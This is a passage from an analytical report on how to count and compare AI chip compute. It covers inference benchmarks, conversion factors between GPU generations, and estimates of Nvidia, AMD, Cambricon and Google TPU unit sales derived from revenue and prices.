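The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius measured this effect on a server with eight B300s, in a test that Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarises. When the caches were stored only in the chips' own memory, 60% of the reading work repeated earlier work. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised the output per chip 3.7-fold, although the number of chips, and therefore of H100e, stayed the same.

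A chip's own memory matters even more for the largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 GB even at 4 bits each. A standard server of eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, so it couldn't hold the model. The weights would fill 71% of the memory in a server with eight H200s but only 4% in a rack with 72 B300s, leaving about 41 GB per H200 and 277 GB per B300 for conversations.

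In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found a similar effect between two chips with equal 8-bit speeds. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a group of eight B300s could keep about 43 million tokens of conversation in memory, compared with 22 million for eight B200s. The difference is larger than the B300's 50% advantage in memory because the model's weights take up the same amount on both.

Chips that share one copy of a model must exchange data for every token, so the speed of the links between them also limits performance. Fast links connect all 72 chips in Nvidia's racks but only eight in its ordinary servers.

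Like many large models, DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only some of its weights for any one token (49 billion), which raises the maximum speed for a single user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates this maximum for GLM-5, another open Chinese model. At 4 bits per weight, each token requires about 21 GB of weights. Eight B200s can together fetch 64 TB per second, so they could generate up to 3,047 tokens per second for one user. With many users, different tokens need different weights, so the chips end up fetching most of the model.

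### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that takes these limits into account. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips by their memory and the communication between chips, as well as by their operations per second. Epoch AI built the index because newer chips can outperform older ones at inference by much more than their peak speeds suggest (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

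The index expresses a chip's capacity in GB300 equivalents. GB300 is Nvidia's name for the B300 in its large racks. The capacity is an estimate from a model of agentic work, and Nexithon Technologies lists three quantities that the model has to balance. Concurrency is the number of requests each chip serves at once, output speed is the tokens per second each request receives, and throughput is the total tokens per second each chip produces. Serving more requests at once raises throughput but slows each request.

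By this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. A B300 in a GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same chip in an eight-chip server, while Nvidia's rated speeds for the two differ by only about 10%. A B300 in an eight-chip server is therefore worth about 13 H100s (25 ÷ 1.9). Most of the gain over the H100 comes from the chip, its memory and its number formats, and the rest from the rack.

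Using the index instead of peak speed would change market shares greatly. Suppose a company owns one million H100s and 100,000 GB300s. The GB300s make up 20% of its compute by peak speed, measured in H100e, but 71% of its agentic inference capacity by the index.

Epoch AI has also applied the index to its chip sales data. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of 8-bit compute became 1.8 times as useful for running agents. At those rates, inference capacity doubles every five and a half months and 8-bit compute every nine. If each type of chip has a fixed score, the improvement per unit of compute must come from a change in the mix of chips, as Blackwell racks made up more of the total.

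The 4.6 figure is a better guide than 8-bit compute to how many AI agents the world's chips can run, but a poor guide to how much training they can do. Like the H20's factor, the figure of 25 applies only to a certain kind of work. With a smaller model or shorter conversations, an H100 would count for more than 0.04. The obvious way to check a modelled factor is to run the same work on both chips.

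### Timing real chips

Three organisations publish most of the cross-chip tests of inference.

| Benchmark | Run by | Workload | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference | MLCommons | A fixed set of AI models and tasks | Tokens per second |
| MLPerf Endpoints | MLCommons | Coding and office agents | Throughput at each level of concurrency |
| InferenceX | SemiAnalysis | Single requests of fixed length, and coding agents (AgentX) | Throughput per chip, dollar and megawatt |
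| AA-AgentPerf | Artificial Analysis | Coding agents | Agents per chip and per megawatt |

MLCommons is a consortium of about 125 members, including chip makers and their customers. Members submit results for hardware they set up themselves. According to *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (Hart, 2026), the latest edition of the consortium's older benchmark, MLPerf Inference v6.1, came out in September 2026 and added tests of agents and of answering questions from retrieved documents.

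A time limit on answers can make a large difference to benchmark results. In the previous edition, v6.0, Nvidia ran the model DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GB300s. StorageReview lists results of 2.49 million tokens a second in the "offline" test, which has no time limit for individual answers, and 1.56 million in the "server" test, where answers must arrive promptly. Google submitted nothing to v6.0, as taekim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

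MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons launched in November 2026, tests a system with different numbers of simultaneous requests and reports all the results. One Vera Rubin NVL72 system, Nvidia's rack for its Rubin chips, produced a total of 804 tokens a second when it served five requests at once, and each user received 161 tokens a second. Nexithon Technologies reports that with 1,536 requests at once, the total rose to 48,929 tokens a second, but each user received only 32 tokens a second and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

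To compare two chips fairly, a tester therefore has to fix the speed that each user receives. NVIDIA does this with a minimum of 50 tokens a second for the Chinese model Kimi K3:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |

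A Rubin chip did 28 times as much work as a GB300 in this test, or 11 times as much per kilowatt, although its 8-bit speed is only 3.5 times as high. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result when Nvidia published the comparison. The GB300s served just one request per chip, so they fetched the model's weights for very little output. A lower speed requirement would probably have let them serve more requests and narrowed the gap.

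SemiAnalysis runs the InferenceX benchmark itself, continuously, on more than 1,000 chips. Its *About InferenceX* criticises static benchmarks because participants often submit software built specially for the test. InferenceX mostly uses public software that customers can install.

AgentX, the agent test within InferenceX, replays recordings of real work. Quilici and colleagues collected 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis employees used the coding agent Claude Code, then removed the content but kept the timing and length of each request. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so a system with enough memory can reuse more than 95% of that input.

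The results include several custom chips. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) found in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that the TPU v7 produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X when all ran GLM-5.2 in FP8. Nvidia's chips did better than the TPU when they ran the model in 4 bits instead, but the model lost some accuracy. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) reported in *AWS Challenger* that Amazon's Trainium3 had better throughput per dollar than every other chip except Rubin.

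AA-AgentPerf, which Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, measures how many agents a system can serve while meeting targets for output speed and for the wait before the first token. Artificial Analysis chose agents per megawatt as the main measure because power increasingly limits how much AI companies can run. Forkast reports that the firm developed the benchmark with Nvidia. In the first round, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro and an H200 supported 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

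Only some of these results can serve as conversion factors, because a factor needs the work done *per chip* and the headline results are often per dollar or per megawatt. If a TPU cost half as much to run as a B200 and produced 1.2 times as many tokens per dollar, it would do only 0.6 times as much work per chip. Multiplying a number of chips by a per-dollar ratio therefore gives the wrong amount of compute.

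### How many Hopper chips is a GB300 worth?

Enough tests have compared the GB300 with the older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) to show how far the factor can move.

| Basis | Compared with | GB300's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed, per chip | H100 | 2.5× |
| Memory bandwidth, per chip | H100 | 2.4× |
| Inference Performance Index, per chip | H100 | 25× |
| AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro, per chip | H200 | 41× |
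| AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro, per megawatt | H200 | 24× |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro, per megawatt | H200 | up to 15× |
| AgentX, Kimi K3, per megawatt | H200 | up to 80× |

The two AgentX figures come from NVIDIA, which chose the points on the curve that suit its newer product. The figures show the effect of model size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 75% more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and stored at 4 bits each they would not fit in the memory of a server with eight H200s.

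The AgentPerf result supports Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300's lead is far larger than its peak speed suggests. AgentPerf's measured 41-fold advantage over the H200 is higher than Epoch's modelled 25-fold advantage over the H100, although the H200 is the better inference chip. In an interview that 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel puts the gain from Hopper to Blackwell at about 30-fold in the best setups and attributes it mainly to hardware.

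But part of the gap comes from software that nobody has adapted for the older chips. Quilici and colleagues explain that Hopper needs specially tuned code for Kimi K3, and that neither Nvidia nor the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, have focused on writing it. H100s can also run smaller models. On Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 was 12 times as cost-effective as an H100. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when serving few users at a time.

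A factor of 25 is therefore reasonable for large models running long agentic tasks in late 2026. Estimates of how many short chatbot answers the world's chips can produce should use a lower factor.

### Training

There is much less public evidence on training. Epoch AI estimates that chips run at 20% to 70% of their peak speed in training, so conversions based on peak speed could in principle be far off. If one type of chip always ran at 20% and another at 70%, the conversion would be off by a factor of 3.5.

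A proper test would train the same model on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips and record the share of peak speed each chip reached. The companies with the largest fleets could do this, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Errors may be smaller for training than for inference. A chip in training processes many tokens together, as it does when it reads a prompt, so its peak speed is closer to the real limit.

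### The case against benchmark factors

The first objection to measured factors is that software changes them quickly. In August 2026, the B200 and AMD's MI355X were equally cost-effective in one AgentX comparison, until an update to vLLM put the B200 ahead. Red Hat, a software company, submitted a B200 result to MLPerf Inference v6.0 that was 50% better than the best result on the same test for the B300, a newer chip. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes software that gave the B200 three times the peak throughput it had with vLLM and beat every comparable published result for the GB300. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reports that software updates quadrupled the performance per watt of the GB200, the rack version of the B200. A data set that used measured factors would have to revise its figure for the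 existing stock of compute whenever software improved.

The required speed matters just as much. SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, summarizes earlier InferenceX results in which Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on the required speed. NVIDIA reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the performance per megawatt of the GB300 on AgentX, but at 160 tokens a second per user, three times the minimum in NVIDIA's MLPerf comparison.

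Even the ranking of the chips depends on the model. On Qwen3.5, Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia's chips more than 20 times better than AMD's at one output speed. On Kimi K3, the MI355X with AMD's own software was more cost-effective than the GB300 over part of the range. B200s and B300s in ordinary servers outperformed Nvidia's large racks per dollar on MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion weights and is small enough not to need a rack.

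Custom chips are harder to compare because public benchmarks use open models, which most developers design for GPUs. Patel says that DeepSeek designed its models for Nvidia's Hopper chips and that they run badly on TPUs, while Google's and Anthropic's models run well there. A benchmark based on DeepSeek would therefore understate how well TPUs perform for their actual users. Google has since reduced this handicap. The first independent results for the TPU v7, in SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), date only from September 2026. By November, the chip was competitive per dollar on four open models, including Kimi K3.

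Many chips have no benchmark results. According to Chen and colleagues, InferenceX is the only inference benchmark that includes the TPU v7, Trainium3, Rubin, AMD's chips and OpenAI's Jalapeño. The chips that SemiAnalysis names do not include Huawei's, Cambricon's or the older TPUs, although Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 1.45 million of one older TPU, the v5e, in 2024 alone.

Defenders of conversion by measured work reply that a factor based on peak speed is stable only because it ignores most of what determines a chip's output. Better software changed the results above by a factor of 1.5 to 4. If Epoch AI's model is right, peak speed understates the GB300's advantage over the H100 in agentic work by a factor of about ten.

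Whether measured work or peak speed is the better basis for conversion depends on the chips being compared. Across generations, the tenfold error from using peak speed is much larger than the effect of software, so even an approximate measured factor is better for estimating inference capacity. Among competing chips of the same generation, software and the choice of model can easily affect results more than the difference in hardware. The TPU v7 and the B300 are within 9% of each other in 8-bit speed, and no benchmark so far supports a stable ranking of the two. H100e remains the more practical unit for a general count that has to cover training, inference and untested chips.

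Existing sales data also lack the detail needed to apply measured factors. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* combines the H100 and H200 in a single row for each quarter, since both count as 1 H100e. To credit the H200 with its extra memory, an analyst would first have to estimate how many chips in each row were H200s.

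## Counting chips from the sellers' revenue: Nvidia, AMD and Cambricon

Analysts need to know the number of chips to use any of these conversion factors. Merchant sellers seldom publish it, but most are listed companies that must publish their revenue. Epoch AI divides revenue by price to estimate how many chips Nvidia, AMD and Cambricon have sold.

### The calculation for one quarter

The analyst isolates the seller's revenue from AI chips, splits it between chip models, and divides each model's revenue by its average selling price:

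Units of model *i* = AI chip revenue × model *i*'s share of that revenue ÷ average selling price of model *i*

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre computing products brought in $32.6 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. Suppose that 97% of this came from hardware, the middle of Epoch AI's range. Nvidia put its revenue from Blackwell, then mainly the B200, at $11 billion, or about 34% of the total. The H20 usually accounted for about 13%, which leaves 53% for the H100 and H200. Epoch AI's price ranges then give these results:

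| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Units at the middle price | Units across the price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $10.7B | $33,000–42,000 | 290,000 | 260,000–330,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $16.7B | $25,000–32,000 | 590,000 | 520,000–670,000 |
| H20 | $4.1B | $10,000–15,000 | 340,000 | 270,000–410,000 |

The H20 brought in about an eighth of the revenue but made up more than a quarter of the chips. An error in how revenue is split between models therefore changes the chip count even when the total revenue is right. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the H20 to the H100 would lower the count by about 46,000 chips and raise the total compute by about 23,000 H100e.

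### Monte Carlo simulation

The last column of the table allows only for uncertainty about prices. To include uncertainty about the other inputs, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for each input from the range that the estimators consider plausible. One draw might have 96% of revenue coming from hardware, 35% of that from the B200, and a B200 price of $40,000, which gives 273,000 chips. The next might have 98%, 33% and $35,500, which gives 297,000.

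The median estimate is the middle result of thousands of draws, and the 90% interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 5%. For the B200 in the last calendar quarter of 2024, Epoch AI obtained a median of 201,000 chips and an interval of 172,000 to 235,000. The median is lower than the 290,000 in the table partly because Nvidia's fiscal quarter runs almost to the end of January. To convert fiscal quarters into calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter, which is slightly wrong when a new chip is replacing an old one.

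The shape of the price distribution matters less than its width. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI now uses log-normal distributions in all its price models, so a price 25% above the middle is as likely as one 20% below it. It previously used uniform distributions for AMD's prices, with every price in the range equally likely, and the change hardly affected the results.

Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Nvidia's are narrower, and Epoch AI has the most confidence in them. But a simulation reflects only the uncertainty assumed in its inputs. If the true price is outside the assumed range, more draws won't reveal the error. Price errors also tend to last several quarters, so adding the quarters together doesn't cancel them out.

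### What Nvidia's revenue includes

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 covers most of calendar 2024. The company reports data-centre revenue separately from revenue from gaming and car chips, and until early 2026 it split data-centre revenue into compute and networking.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $15.0B | $11.3B |
| Fiscal 2024 | $47.5B | $38.9B |
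| Fiscal 2025 | $115.3B | $102.3B |
| Fiscal 2026, first three quarters | $131.4B | $111.0B |

These totals are the best part of the evidence because auditors check the annual figures, which cover every customer, including buyers unknown to the press. The exception is fiscal 2023, for which Nvidia gave no explicit split, so Epoch AI assumes that compute was 75% of the total.

Epoch AI leaves out networking revenue, which comes from the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue still includes some things that aren't AI chips, such as software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI allows 1% to 5% of compute revenue for these services.

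Revenue from server parts is harder to remove. Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, and one estimate puts the price of a server with eight H100s at 38% more than the GPUs alone. If a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from such servers, as a 2023 article estimated, the extra parts would account for about 5% of that revenue. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most of the other servers. Epoch AI leaves the server parts in the revenue figure and sets its price ranges high and wide enough to allow for them. Its "price" is therefore Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU, which can be higher than the price of a GPU on its own.

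### Splitting the revenue by model

Nvidia doesn't regularly report sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the mix from remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports and calls. Some remarks include figures. Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025, and that the H20 brought in $4.6 billion. By October 2025, the B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Others are vague, such as the statement that H100 revenue was "much higher" than the A100's by January 2023.

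Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's revenue from the chips made for China partly from China's share of sales. China accounted for 19% of data-centre sales while Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800, the first two versions it designed to comply with export rules, so Epoch AI assigns those two chips about 20% of revenue.

Some chips have no separate figures. Epoch AI combines the H200 with the H100 and the B100 with the B200. It also sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, to zero, which attributes its revenue to the other chips.

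### What Nvidia's chips cost

Nvidia last published a list price for a flagship AI product in 2020, when a server with eight A100s cost $199,000. Later prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by executives.

| Chip | Period | Price range | Middle price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
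| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H800 | 2023 | $25,000–35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

The H100's price is least certain for 2023, when buyers reportedly faced a severe shortage. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the GPUs in an eight-chip server cost $24,000 each, but Epoch AI found no other report of a price that low at the time. By September 2024, SemiAnalysis put the price at $20,000 to $23,000. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is higher, partly because it also covers server parts and the more expensive H200.

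Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 960,000 H20s in 2024, compared with the analysts' estimate of around one million reported by Reuters. The two counts aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI also used the Reuters figures to set its price range for the chip.

Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks of 72. For a rack of B200s, SemiAnalysis estimates $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of that money counts as networking revenue. As a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price, Epoch AI uses 18%, which was networking's share of data-centre revenue in the quarter it examined. It judged that the evidence pointed to $35,000 to $40,000 of compute revenue per GPU, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls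 "somewhat unprincipled".

Epoch AI estimates the B300's price by adding 10% to 20% to the B200's range. The B300 has about 100 GB more memory, which costs Nvidia about $1,500 at $15 per GB. That would add $6,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75% (1,500 ÷ 0.25). HSBC estimates that a rack of B300s costs about 15% more than a rack of B200s. Apple reportedly paid more, at $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU, but it isn't one of the largest buyers.

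### Testing the model against Nvidia's own count

In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave analysts a rare chance to check their estimates. He announced that Nvidia had sold four million Hopper GPUs and three million Blackwell GPUs (six million by his count of dies) outside China. Epoch AI's model covers the same period:

| Generation | Model's estimate | Sum of quarterly 90% intervals | Nvidia's figure |
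|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 4.3 million | 3.6–5.1 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.54 million | 2.2–3.0 million | 3 million |

The Hopper estimate is 8% too high, which is within the range. The Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, and Nvidia's figure is slightly above even the sum of the upper limits of the quarterly intervals, 2.97 million chips.

The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI had already used Nvidia's announcement to set its price assumptions. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its code was using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the mistake raised its estimate of Hopper chips above the number Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI increased its price assumptions, which brought the estimate back almost to its earlier level.

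Huang also said the four million Hopper chips brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI gets about $126 billion by multiplying Nvidia's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share. At $25,000 per chip, that would be five million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to four million. At $30,000, it would be 4.2 million.

Several things could explain the missing $26 billion:

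- Server parts could account for roughly $7 billion, if they were about 5% of revenue. But Huang's total should arguably include them too.
- One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, which Epoch AI's method would count mostly as Hopper revenue.
- Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion in 2024 and could have been larger than Epoch AI assumes.
- Epoch AI may have assigned too little revenue to the A100 or Blackwell.
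- Huang may have rounded down to $100 billion.

The first three total perhaps $12 billion to $15 billion, so rounding or a wrong split between generations probably explains much of the rest.

A wrong revenue split would also explain part of the Blackwell shortfall, since the model has too many Hopper chips and too few Blackwell ones, but it can't explain all of it. Moving about $8 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to four million but add only about 200,000 Blackwell chips, less than half the shortfall. Nvidia's remarks about the split in 2025 were also fairly specific, which makes an error there less likely.

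The most likely explanation for the remainder seems to be that the model's Blackwell prices are too high. Its 2.54 million chips imply revenue of about $100 billion. For three million chips to bring in the same revenue, the average price would have to be about $33,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200 alone. HSBC's rack price could support that average, since it comes to about $30,000 per GPU after subtracting 18% for networking. The average would also be lower if Nvidia sold many standalone B200s or B100s, which cost less than the chips in racks.

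Another Nvidia statement fits a higher count. The company said that by April 2025 its largest cloud customers were installing nearly 1,000 Blackwell racks a week. At 1,000 racks a week, they would install 936,000 GPUs in a full quarter, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 650,000 for the second quarter of 2025. However, the installation rate at one time isn't a measure of sales over a quarter.

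The two errors partly offset each other in the number of chips, but less so in compute, because each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. The model gives 10.7 million H100e for the two generations together. Nvidia's own counts give 11.6 million, or 8% more.

### Nvidia's disclosures since October 2025

The test uses Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates. Epoch AI has since extended its sales data, most recently on November 24, 2026. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's compute revenue rose 58% from a year earlier to $51.3 billion, while its networking revenue more than tripled to $11.0 billion. Its total data-centre revenue grew by 75%, so using that figure in place of chip revenue would have overstated the growth.

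That substitution has become more tempting since May 2026, when Nvidia (2026) announced that it would divide data-centre revenue by type of customer, with one category for the largest cloud and consumer internet companies ("Hyperscale") and another for everyone else. On that quarter's earnings call, an executive still gave the old split "for your models", with $60 billion of compute revenue and $15 billion of networking revenue, according to Moomoo's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027 earnings conference call*, a transcript on a brokerage's website.

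Nvidia's new revenue categories don't help to count chips, and they have already changed. Nvidia first reported Hyperscale revenue of $33.8 billion for the quarter to January 2026. A quarter later, after a reclassification, it raised that figure to $42.2 billion, while the data-centre total stayed at $62.3 billion.

For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. An error of one percentage point in networking's share of that revenue changes the estimate of compute revenue by about $1.1 billion, or 27,000 chips at $40,000 each.

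Nvidia also announced in those results that its Vera Rubin racks had shipped, so analysts now need a price and a revenue share for a third generation. Deliveries and revenue can also fall in different quarters. Epoch AI noted in the autumn that Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin chips but had recognised no revenue from them by the end of July. A revenue model also misses finished chips still in the seller's inventory. Epoch AI adjusts for these at Nvidia and AMD when it estimates how many components the industry uses.

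Outside forecasts can help analysts estimate the product mix, but they can't be put straight into the formula. In *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce predicted that Blackwell would make up 71% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026. This is a share of units, but the formula uses a share of revenue, which also depends on the prices of the other chips.

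### AMD: guessing the AI share

AMD's data-centre revenue combines its Instinct AI chips with its EPYC server processors, and the company rarely reports them separately. Epoch AI has two firm figures. AMD said Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, about 40% of the data-centre total, and that its MI300 chips brought in more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. The other quarterly figures are estimates.

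| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34B | 30% | $0.7B | 68,000 |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83B | 36% | over $1B | 98,000 |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55B | 42% | $1.5B | 142,000 |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86B | 47% | $1.8B | 171,000 |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67B | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7B | 122,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24B | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3B | 77,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $4.34B | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4B | 114,000 |

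The annual figure limits the error for 2024. If one quarter's estimate is too high, another must be too low, and the total of about 480,000 chips depends mainly on prices and the mix of chips. Epoch AI had no such figure for 2025. It lowered the Instinct share for the first half because US export controls blocked the MI308, AMD's chip for China, and because demand for the MI325X was weak. For the second quarter, the top of the assumed range is 1.6 times the bottom, even before accounting for uncertainty about prices. For the third quarter, Epoch AI's documentation gives two different ranges, 40% to 53% and 35% to 50%.

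AMD's prices are also less certain than Nvidia's. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, and Microsoft reportedly pays about $10,000. The range for the MI325X is $10,000 to $20,000, and the low end reflects discounts for large buyers. The MI350X and MI355X cost $22,000 to $30,000. Because of these higher prices, Epoch AI estimates fewer chips for the third quarter of 2025 than for the last quarter of 2024, although revenue was similar or higher.

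At least one entry in the mix is questionable. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 110,000 units of the MI300A, a chip for scientific supercomputers, in 2024, but the only large order in its documentation is 44,500 units for the El Capitan supercomputer. According to the documentation, sales also declined after the third quarter, yet the estimate is highest in the fourth. If AMD sold only those 44,500 and the rest of the money came from the MI300X, the company's estimated total compute for 2024 would fall by only about 3%, because the MI300A is cheap and even a large error in its unit count involves little revenue.

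### Cambricon: working back from units to price

Cambricon reports how many units it sells, so analysts can calculate the price instead of assuming it. Its annual report for 2025 gives sales of 117,436 units across all products. The only complication is that this includes small "edge" chips for devices outside data centres, which Epoch AI removes in four steps:

1. Cambricon reported that unit sales grew by 201.57% in 2025, which means it sold 38,943 units in 2024 (117,436 ÷ 3.0157).
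2. It produced 127,673 units in 2025, 409.84% more than the year before, so it made 25,042 in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that these were all Siyuan 590s and that Cambricon sold them that year. The other 13,901 units sold must then have been edge chips.
3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 470 yuan each. At that price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 came from about 7,200 chips.
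4. Subtracting these from the total leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.

Cambricon's data-centre products brought in 6.48 billion yuan that year, or about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per Siyuan 590. The same calculation gives $6,400 for 2024. The revenue includes complete servers, so these figures probably overstate the price of the chip alone.

The second step is the weakest, because the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products and some of the 25,042 units may have been edge chips. But other evidence supports the assumption. Independent estimates of Siyuan 590 shipments in 2024 range from 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of these chips, or 80%, and Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, accounted for 79.1% of its revenue.

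The estimate for 2025 hardly depends on this assumption. If Cambricon had sold only 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, the same steps would give about 107,600 chips for 2025, 2% fewer. The conversion factor is a larger problem, since the chip's reported speeds differ by 35%.

To explain the 26% rise in the price in yuan, Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance could demand a discount in 2024 because it was almost the only large buyer and was adopting an unproven chip. In 2025, the US government blocked sales of the H20 to China, and four new companies joined Cambricon's five largest customers. Press reports from September 2025 gave a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, slightly above the calculated average, as one would expect if the biggest customers still received discounts.

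The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. Epoch AI divides each year's units between quarters in proportion to revenue, which assumes a constant price within the year. If the price rose during 2025, this method assigns too many chips to the later quarters.

The calculation will also become harder for 2026. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 units, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its faster successor, the Siyuan 690, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI cites. Once Cambricon sells both chips in large numbers, analysts will no longer be able to work out the price or number of either one from total units and revenue alone. They will have to estimate the mix, as they do for Nvidia and AMD.

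## Counting chips without a sales figure: Google, Amazon and Huawei

Dividing revenue by price gives a chip count only if the company sells its chips. For years, Google and Amazon kept theirs, running their own software on them or renting them to cloud customers, and rental income doesn't show how many chips generated it. Huawei sells its Ascend chips but doesn't report how many. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's chip count from its supplier's accounts, Amazon's mainly from one sentence in an earnings release, and Huawei's from other analysts' estimates.

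### Google's spending, from Broadcom's accounts

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so its spending on them is part of Broadcom's published revenue. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in fiscal 2024, which ended about two months before the calendar year. That figure includes networking chips, but Broadcom's executives have said that custom AI chips make up 65% to 70% of it, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion.

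The next step is to subtract what other companies paid. Broadcom's other main custom-chip customer in 2024 was Meta, whose spending is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Meta disclosed paying Broadcom about $987 million. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google, or slightly more if some of Meta's payment was for products other than custom chips.

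Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Taking 65% of that as custom-chip revenue gives $13 billion. Epoch AI had no such disclosure to subtract this time, so it estimated Google's share in two ways. Analysts attribute about 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to Google, or roughly $12 billion. Google's capital spending also rose by about 75% that year, and if its TPU purchases grew at the same rate, they totaled $12 billion to $13 billion. The second method would overstate TPU purchases if Google had shifted its spending towards buildings or networks, but the two results agree, and other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

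### What a TPU costs

Google doesn't publish what it pays for a TPU. Epoch AI estimates the price with a bill-of-materials model, which adds up what the chip costs to make, and then adds Broadcom's profit. The model has four parts:

- The logic die, which does the calculations. Its cost depends on the price of a silicon wafer, the size of the die and the yield (the share of dies that work).
- High-bandwidth memory, at the going price per gigabyte.
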